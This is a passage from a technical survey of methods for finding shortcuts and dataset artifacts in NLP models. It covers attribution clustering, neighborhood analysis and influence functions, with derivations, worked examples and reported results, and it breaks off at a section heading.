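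They also found that the highest-scoring word was usually in the text that annotators had written. It was in the hypothesis for 76 to 96 percent of MultiNLI examples, depending on the label, and in the claim for 84 to 99.9 percent of FEVER examples. These percentages suggest that the models neglect the other text, especially since hypotheses tend to be shorter than premises, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Du and colleagues computed the attributions only for the final part of the network, which receives BERT's output. By that point, BERT has mixed information between the words, so a high score for a word in the hypothesis may partly reflect the premise.

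They turned this comparison into a shortcut score for each training example. The score also depends on how similar the example's attributions were after the first pass through the data and at the end of training, because they expected models to learn shortcuts first. They then retrained BERT to be less confident on high-scoring examples. Accuracy on HANS, where guessing gets 50 percent, rose from 52.2 to 58.0 percent. With the scores shuffled among the examples, it still rose to 55.3 percent, so about half the gain did not depend on which examples had high scores. On a set of hard MultiNLI examples, the real scores raised accuracy from 75.4 to 77.1 percent, while the shuffled ones lowered it to 73.7 percent.

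### Grouping examples by their attributions

A word list averages over all examples, so it can hide a strategy that the model uses in only some of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for images in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups examples by where their attributions fall.

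SpRAy first creates a heatmap for each image by passing the model's output backward through the network. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the pixels' relevance scores add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, measures how similar they are and groups them by spectral clustering. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues from the clustering indicates well-separated groups. A person looks at the groups and judges whether the model's strategy in each one is valid.

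SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for a classifier of horse photos. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright photos and the other in wide photos. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

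In a second model, SpRAy showed that the padding around the edges of photos affected the prediction of "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A later extension in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) displays the groups on a two-dimensional map, where people can look for them by eye. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that the method struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images break the pattern.

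Heatmaps of texts are hard to compare because the same word can appear anywhere in a text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) therefore represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each vocabulary word. It keeps the attribution scores of the five highest-scoring words, sets all other entries to zero and groups the texts with a standard clustering method.

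They first planted a rule in SST-2 that depends on two special tokens occurring together. When they used gradient norms, one of the three clusters contained exactly the 227 texts with the rule. This cluster showed that the tokens work together, which a ranked word list does not show.

They then clustered 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative. The top terms in one of the five clusters were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In this cluster, 98 percent of the reviews contained a numerical rating, compared with about 10 percent of the whole sample. The cluster included half of the reviews with ratings, and in most of the rated reviews outside it, the rating had received little attribution. With IG instead of the gradient norm, the best cluster had a precision of only 0.13. Clustering the vectors that BERT uses for classification had worked perfectly on the planted rule, but reached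 a precision of only 0.12 on this real artifact.

The method revealed a group of non-toxic Wikipedia comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These automatically generated comments make up more than 1 percent of the test set, and neither "redirect" nor "talk" stood out by pointwise mutual information (PMI).

Ebert and colleagues also measured how much the words with the highest average scores change the model's predictions, something Wang and colleagues' annotators could not judge. They inserted the top ten words for toxicity, one at a time, into 10,000 non-toxic comments. The predicted probability of "toxic" rose by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 points for the ten words with the highest PMI. The test shows that the model relies on the ten highest-scoring words, but these were all insults or swear words, which are mostly legitimate features. About ten identity terms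 that earlier researchers had suspected of being artifacts, such as "gay" and "muslim", raised the probability by only 6 points.

Since the lists ignore word order, the method cannot detect patterns in order, position or text length. Ebert and colleagues add that it misses when an NLI model relies on the hypothesis alone.

### Changes in a word's neighbors

Fine-tuning, the training that adapts a pretrained language model to a task, changes how the model represents words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues used these changes to search for shortcuts. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the words represented most similarly to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterward, they included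 "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled".

To score a word, they find its 100 nearest neighbors before and after fine-tuning and compare the two sets. If $N_i$ and $N_i'$ are the $i$-th neighbors before and after, and $f^*$ is the probability that a reference classifier gives to one label, the score is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big|f^*(N_i)-f^*(N_i')\big|$$

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on a random sample. "Film", which was not tied to either label, scored 0.03 both times.

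The reference classifier in this experiment came from the random sample. No such clean reference is available when searching for unknown artifacts, so Chew and colleagues then used the suspect model itself. On a balanced sample of CivilComments, the top confirmed word was "Canada". Its neighbors had changed from other countries to words like "ridiculous" and "stupid", and 94 percent of the comments containing "Canada" were toxic.

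Annotators confirmed as shortcuts 53 percent of the top 50 words for SST-2, 43 percent for CivilComments and 40 percent for Amazon reviews. Chew and colleagues compare the SST-2 figure with the 32 percent that Wang and colleagues achieved on that dataset, and point out that their own method needs no second dataset. But Chew's annotators answered a different question from Wang's, whether the word is "causally related to the labels". They confirmed "not" as a shortcut for SST-2 and "average" for Amazon, although both words bear on sentiment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, and neither figure measures how many of the words affect predictions.

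### Adding up scores by attention head

Scores can also be combined by model component. Eshuijs and colleagues based their method for GPT-2 on such an analysis. They had planted an actor's name in negative training reviews. They then took 200 positive reviews containing that name, replaced it with a random name, and copied the resulting activations, one component at a time, into the model's run on the original review. On average, a few attention heads in the last layers changed the prediction most, especially one of them.

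Their attribution score measures how much label information these heads take from each word:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in H}A^{l,h}_{i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W^{l,h}\big)$$

$H$ is the set of heads whose output strongly favors one label in the review. For head $h$ in layer $l$, $A_i^{l,h}$ is the attention to word $i$ from the position where the model gives its answer. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ maps the word's current representation $x_i^{\,l-1}$ to the output the head would pass on, and LD measures how far this output favors one label over the other. A word therefore scores highly only if a head both attends to it and would pass on output from it that favors one label.

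Because the method identifies particular heads, researchers can try to repair the model by switching them off. When Eshuijs and colleagues did this, the average accuracy lost to misleading names fell from about 30 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point.

The score can mislead when a model has combined information from the whole sentence. The model may store the result at the final period, which would then receive a high score although it only holds information from other words. Adding up such scores over a dataset could put the period at the top of the list.

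### Fixed positions in time series

In a dataset of time series, such as heart recordings, every example has the same number of measurements, so researchers can average gradients by position. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, used these averages to detect a spike planted at the first measurement of every training example in one class. In one dataset, the spike reduced a network's test accuracy from 90 to 49 percent.

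For position $t$ and class $c$ with $n_c$ examples, they average the gradient of the training loss $L$ and take its absolute value. The score for the class is the largest of these values divided by their sum:

$$\delta_{t,c}=\left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{it}}\right|,\qquad \mathrm{SAG}(c)=\frac{\max_t\delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t\delta_{t,c}}$$

The score approaches 1 if the model is sensitive to a single position. The method reports a shortcut if the score exceeds 0.15. It found the affected class in 19 of the 24 altered datasets and raised no false alarms on the 24 original versions. In four of the altered datasets, it also flagged the class without the spike.

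These rates are probably too favorable. Ibarra and colleagues planted the spike in 40 datasets and kept the 24 in which it clearly harmed test performance. The threshold is also just above the highest score on any original dataset, 0.146, and they do not report choosing it on separate data. That score came from the shortest series, with 24 measurements, where perfectly even gradients would give 0.04. For a series of 900 measurements, they would give 0.001, so a single threshold is much stricter for long series than for short ones.

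## How influence functions trace a prediction to training examples, and how accurate they are

Unlike attribution scores, which highlight words in an input, influence functions highlight training examples by estimating how a prediction would change if one of them had more or less weight in training. A reader who sees the whole example with its label might notice a pattern that no single word reveals, such as word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis.

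A direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Repeating this for every example in SNLI would take more than half a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates all these effects from a single trained model.

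### Deriving the formula

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ toward the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples.

Start by giving one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

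Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ removes the example entirely.

Next, work out how far the parameters move. At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise some small step would still lower the loss. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ to the gradient, so the parameters have to shift until the rest of the gradient cancels this out. A small shift $\Delta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Setting $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ to zero gives

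$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry measures how fast the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so together they describe how the loss curves around $\hat\theta$. The formula uses the inverse of $H$ because the parameters have to move further to cancel the added gradient in directions where the loss curves less.

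Finally, multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on the test example. For removal, $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the minus signs cancel and the test loss changes by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this score is positive, removing $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ was helpful. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of giving $z$ more weight. Han and colleagues compute the test loss for the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. A positive score then means that the training example supports the prediction, which is useful when looking for shortcuts.

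### The smallest case

Suppose the training data is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 4. The gradient for the value 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 changes the mean by $\tfrac15\cdot(-6)=-1.2$. The mean of the other four values is 2.5, so the exact change is −1.5.

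| Removed value | Estimated change in the mean | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The estimates are too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing one of the five values leaves four fifths of that curvature, so the actual change is $-1.2/0.8=-1.5$. With 5,000 values, the estimates would be only 0.02 percent too small. The five-value estimates are all too small by the same factor, so they still rank the values correctly, and the ranking is mainly what matters when searching for artifacts.

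Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters adds another error. For a test value of 3, the loss at $\theta=4$ is 0.5 and its slope is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 lowers this loss by 1.2, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. The exact decrease is 0.375. The formula gets the sign right but overestimates the decrease because the slope of the loss changes between $\theta=4$ and $\theta=2.5$.

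Removing the 4 has no effect because the model already fits it perfectly. Similarly, Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a training example's influence is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This could hide an artifact. If a model has learned that "nobody" indicates contradiction, it will fit thousands of SNLI examples almost perfectly, so each will have a tiny gradient. Removing any one of them would change little anyway, because the others contain the same pattern.

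### What the Hessian contributes

Without the Hessian, the formula would be the dot product of two gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the test example's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (3, 0) and B has (0, 1), so their dot products with the test gradient are 3 and 1. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing each product by the matching curvature gives 0.3 for A and 1 for B. A's score falls because changing the first parameter would raise the loss on many other training examples, so A can shift it only slightly.

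Koh and Liang found that the Hessian correction mattered for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made the model worse at recognizing a test image of a 7, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed helpful.

They also tested whether influence could expose a problem they had created themselves. They took hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, and deleted 20 of the children who had not returned to the hospital. Three of the remaining four had returned. A logistic regression trained on these records misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the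 four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Why neural networks are harder

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training from different random parameters usually ends at different ones. Where training stops, the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or using its inverse may give an estimated parameter change in the wrong direction.

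The derivation also assumes that the gradient is zero at the end of training, but researchers tend to stop before then. If they retrain the model without an example, it changes because of both the missing example and the additional training.

The Hessian is also far too large. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries.

When the Hessian has no inverse, researchers usually apply damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. If the curvature in some direction is 0, its inverse is undefined, but with $\lambda=0.01$ the inverse becomes 100. Damping has the same effect as penalizing the parameters for moving away from their current values. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. For common loss functions,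 the Gauss-Newton Hessian never has negative curvature.

To deal with the size, Koh and Liang avoid writing down the Hessian at all. They need only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test example, and they can reuse it for every training example. One way to approximate it is to start with $r_0=v$ and repeat

$$r_{j}=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1}$$

With a single parameter, $H=0.5$ and $v=1$, this produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct value of 2. Each step takes about as much computation as a gradient, and one can estimate $H$ from a few random training examples at a time. The method, called LiSSA, converges slowly. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), it typically needs hundreds to thousands of steps.

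EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer of the network separately. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the exact table of curvature values would have about 350 billion entries. EK-FAC approximates it with two 768-by-768 tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that the inputs and the gradients are independent. A further pass through the data corrects part of the error from this assumption, and without that pass the method is called K-FAC. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used damped Gauss-Newton curvature to apply influence functions to large language models.

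TracIn, from 2020, needs no Hessian because it follows the training process. A training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\eta_t$ times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over the steps, or over copies of the model saved during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

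With only the final model, this simplifies to comparing gradients. It takes even less computation to ignore gradients and look for training texts whose embeddings or words resemble those of the test text.

Approximating the Hessian poorly can give worse results than leaving it out. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test in which methods had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat examples, given a set of other toxic examples. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.007 for a random one. Cosine similarity between gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian, scored 0.631. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152 and took more than three times as long. Similarity between embeddings scored 0.544 in less than a tenth of the time gradient similarity took. BM25, a search-engine formula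 that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, scored 0.292.

### The dispute over accuracy

Koh and Liang compared their influence estimates with actual retraining and found a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn and retrained the network. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on one test image had a correlation of 0.86.

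Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of influence estimates depends on the network. They first tested networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

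A crude approximation of the Hessian cannot explain these failures, since the researchers used the exact Hessian and LiSSA did only slightly worse. But each correlation covers one test example and about a sixth of a very small training set. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, Basu and colleagues found that even the results of retraining were noisy, so there is no reliable standard for judging the estimates there.

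Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates do not predict retraining, but argue that this is the wrong comparison. Damped influence functions describe a local adjustment of the trained model $\theta^s$, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

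Here $\epsilon$ is positive and is the weight removed from $z$. $D_i$ measures how much the prediction for training example $i$ has changed, so the first term keeps the other predictions close to what they were. The middle term makes the model do worse on $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. This avoids the problem of early stopping, because further training on the other examples would not improve the objective.

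One experiment compared the two standards on networks trained on handwritten digits, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
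| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The difference is large, although a few examples with large effects may account for part of it. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. The multilayer perceptron's rank correlation with retraining was 0.01, so the −0.55 in the table does not mean the estimates were systematically backward.

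The high correlations show that influence functions approximate the PBRF well, but whether the PBRF is useful depends on the user's goal. It suits explaining an existing model's predictions, because retraining could change a prediction merely by following a different training path. It does not show whether a new model trained without certain examples would still learn the shortcut, which is what someone repairing a dataset needs to know.

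This interpretation has become common. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes damped Gauss-Newton influence as exact for the PBRF rather than as an approximation of the classical formula. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the effect of retraining almost exactly. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data, so the final model depends only on each example's weight. Training is a sequence of small updates, so the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to each example's weight. Computing this derivative, called a metagradient, requires neither a Hessian nor the assumption that training reached a minimum.

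They tested the method by removing random sets of 1 percent of the training examples and retraining. For the image classifier ResNet-9, the predicted and actual test losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

The setup may explain part of this gap, because the test measured changes in one particular model, while the older methods predict the average change over random starting points and data orders. Still, the result suggests that earlier failures came mostly from how researchers approximated the derivative, not from using a derivative to predict the effect of removing examples.

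The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so users have to modify them first. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model, and each test query requires its own. Tracing 1,000 predictions separately would therefore take about as much compute as 1,000 training runs, although one metagradient would be enough to trace their average loss.

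### Whether different methods agree

Few users have the computing power for an exact calculation, so it matters whether the methods that need less computation at least identify the same examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and ranked 1,000 training documents for each combination.

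Methods of the same type mostly agreed on which of two documents was more relevant, but methods of different types often disagreed. Using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another would rank higher was consistently more than 75 percent accurate only when both methods were of the same type. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Rankings from gradient-based methods had almost no correlation with those from embedding-based methods.

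Rankings from scores that use a Hessian were almost uncorrelated on average with rankings from plain gradient scores, yet one predicted the other well in the pairwise test. That test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each test example, so both results can hold if the two methods rank documents in the same order for some test examples and in reverse order for others. The methods would then identify the same documents as important but often differ on whether a document helped or harmed the prediction.

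Schoenegger and Roth also read the top five documents for 60 pairs of rankings. The documents BM25 ranked highest often shared only a prompt template with the test example. Gradients and embeddings tended to group documents by what the answer does. Some lists from these two methods combined refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, which have little in common except that neither solves a task.

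The study measures only how much the methods agree, so it does not establish which type is accurate. Its results show that text similarity is a poor substitute for influence in practice.

### Whether the top examples have the property

In a search for artifacts, the top-ranked examples are useful only if they have the feature behind the prediction. If they merely resemble the test example in some other way, a reader may suspect the wrong feature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with language models in three steps:

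1. Find all training sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names that make up a fact.
2. Train one model on the full data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong, so that the property must have come from the removed sentences.
3. Rank a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on these items and count how many of the top ten have the property.

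Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and training sentences are ranked by the difference in their influence on the two. The models use the GPT-2 design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared K-FAC, plain gradient similarity and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. For the largest models, the table shows the best precision at 10 among the three methods.

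| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% |
| Words that depend on negation | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
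| Facts, from a general corpus | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | As above | 26% |

K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar was best for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the other properties.

The sentences without the property were usually still related to the test sentence. For "The boy hurt himself", one such sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", which also requires a pronoun to match its subject. For the facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that this comes from scaling all gradients to the same length,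 which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

Even the sentences that had the property often shared the test item's exact words. For words that depend on negation, about 30 percent of the retrieved sentences contained a different word of that kind, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". For reflexive pronouns and questions, the share was less than 3 percent. A reader who saw only sentences with "himself" would probably suspect that word rather than reflexive pronouns in general. They may be right, since a model can learn to use "himself" separately from "herself".

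The rankings for reflexive pronouns and negation were much less useful without the comparison with an incorrect sentence. Someone searching for an unknown artifact usually has no incorrect sentence to compare against, because writing one requires guessing which feature matters. The study also trained each model only once, and its filters may have missed some sentences with the property.

### A check by retraining

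Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether influential sentences matter even if they don't contain the grammatical phenomenon being studied. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their combined influence on several hundred test pairs. They set aside all sentences that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained the model again.

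On test pairs not used in the ranking, removing the highest-ranked sentences always lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest instead lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

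In the full ranking, a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon itself, and the maximum was 34.1 percent. Most of the list would count as wrong by the standard of Sindlinger and colleagues, but removing such sentences clearly changed what the models learned.

Most of these sentences shared part of the phenomenon's structure. In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the influential sentences met the phenomenon's structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as the random sentences did, with a median of 4.7. Their words were only 15 to 33 percent more similar to those of the test pairs than the random sentences' words were, as measured by BM25.

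This seems to conflict with the finding that retrieved sentences usually repeat the test item's exact words. One reason may be that Dai and colleagues had already set aside the sentences containing the phenomenon, which are the most likely to repeat those words. Another may be that they ranked sentences by their influence on hundreds of test pairs at once. A word that occurs in only one pair has little effect on such a ranking, while the effect of a structure common to all the pairs accumulates. If the second reason is right, a search for abstract artifacts should combine influence scores over many predictions before anyone reads the top examples.

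The retraining results support the ranking only for large groups. Removing a set of 60,000 sentences can lower accuracy even if many of them are irrelevant, but a person looking for an artifact might read only the top 20. The largest losses also came mostly from phenomena that the models had barely learned, where even a small change in the data may alter the answers.

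## From influential examples to a suspected feature

An influence function ranks whole training examples, so someone has to work out what the top ones have in common. A training pair from MultiNLI may resemble the test pair in length, topic, grammar and wording at once. To address this, researchers have tested whether the influential examples share a suspected feature, and have marked the words that make those examples influential.

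### Testing a feature named in advance

Han and colleagues suspected that BERT predicts "entailment" because of word overlap, and checked this with influence functions. They trained one BERT model on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", and another on 10,000 passages from SST-2. To save computation, they kept the first 8 of BERT's 12 layers fixed. Even so, ranking the training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

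They first tested the scores. For each test example, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, over five random starting points.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most opposed to it | +0.2 | +2.0 |
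| Influence closest to zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The supportive examples clearly mattered as a group. The opposing ones had little effect, and for sentiment the change was well within the margin of error. Each group contained 1,000 examples, so the test provides little evidence about the few top-ranked examples that a person would read.

For NLI, the top examples looked unrelated to the test pair at first. One test pair had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". A pair supporting the model's answer of entailment had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another supporting pair matched "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". In both of these pairs, as in the test pair, the premise and hypothesis share many words. The second also reverses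 the order of its parts, as the test pair does. The pairs that most opposed the prediction had high word overlap too.

Attribution scores for the test input would not have led to the same suspicion. In sentiment analysis, training examples containing the word with the highest attribution score tended to be more influential, so the two methods agreed. In NLI, such examples tended to be less influential.

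To measure the role of overlap, Han and colleagues fitted a curve for each test example. Let $s_i$ be the influence of training pair $i$, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let $o_i$ be its overlap, which is 1 if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The curve is

$$o_i\approx a\,s_i^2+b\,s_i+c$$

The fit includes a squared term because strongly supportive and strongly opposing examples both affect the prediction. If both kinds have high overlap and the examples in between do not, a straight line would be nearly flat, but $a$ would be clearly positive. If overlap were unrelated to influence, $a$ should be about 0.

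On HANS, the average value of $a$ was $3.28\times10^{-3}$ when the model predicted entailment and $3.30\times10^{-3}$ when it predicted non-entailment. On 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it was $0.65\times10^{-3}$. Ignoring the linear term, the HANS values mean that a training pair with influence ten standard deviations from average would have about 33 percentage points more overlap than a pair with average influence. For MultiNLI, the difference would be 6.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the model responds to overlap on HANS whichever answer it gives, and relies on it less for ordinary text.

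They then added "not" to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, which made the pairs non-entailed. The value for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 (times $10^{-3}$), and the value for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They interpret this as two artifacts competing. The −1.13 casts some doubt on the method, because the original pairs contained no negation and the value should have been close to zero. The 0.27 would therefore mean little without the original value to compare it with.

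Han and colleagues warn that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploited it. For instance, every HANS test pair has complete overlap. Training pairs with high overlap also resemble these test pairs in other ways, such as repeating whole phrases, and the model may be using one of those similarities. The value may be lower on MultiNLI only because fewer of its test pairs have high overlap.

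The fit also requires a number $o_i$ for every training example, so someone has to specify the feature first. The fit can only rank features that someone already suspects.

### Marking words inside influential examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed training-feature attribution (TFA), which avoids this requirement for single words. It calculates how much each word in a training example contributed to that example's influence score.

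For a simple model, the calculation is exact. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, work it out for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of $X$ are the training examples, with features $x_{ik}$ and labels $y_i$, the prediction for a test example $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\sum_k x_{ik}\,(Ax)_k,\qquad A=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

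Each term is the contribution of one feature in one training example. Suppose one training review contains "good" and "8/10" and has the label +1, and another contains only "good" and has the label −1. With $\lambda=1$, a test review containing both features gets a prediction of 0.4. The first training review contributes 0.6 and the second −0.2. A ranking of examples would show only these totals. The formula also splits the 0.6 into 0.4 from "8/10" and 0.2 from "good", so the rating mattered more than the word in that review.

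A neural network has no such exact formula, so TFA uses gradients:

1. Choose a prediction and score the influence of every training example on it.
2. For each of the most influential examples, calculate how the influence score would change if the embedding of each word changed slightly. Reduce this gradient to one number per word.
3. Combine the results from many examples to find candidate features.

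Koh and Liang had already calculated step 2's gradient in 2017, but they used it to alter training images so that a model would make mistakes.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried two methods for the first step. The first, relative influence, divides an example's influence by the size of the parameter change it causes. Without this correction, the same few unusual or mislabeled examples tend to rank highest for many different predictions. The second, similarity, uses the distance between BERT's internal representations of the two texts and doesn't estimate what happened in training.

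There are three ways to present the results. A heatmap shows the influential examples with their important words highlighted. A word count takes the top-scoring word from each training example in the top and bottom 10 percent by influence, and lists the most frequent of these words. A discriminator is a small classifier that doesn't use the gradient-based word scores. It learns to tell the top 10 percent from the bottom 10 percent by the words they contain, and the words with the largest weights become the candidate features. Only the heatmap shows words in context, so it is the best option for finding abstract features.

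### Results on known artifacts
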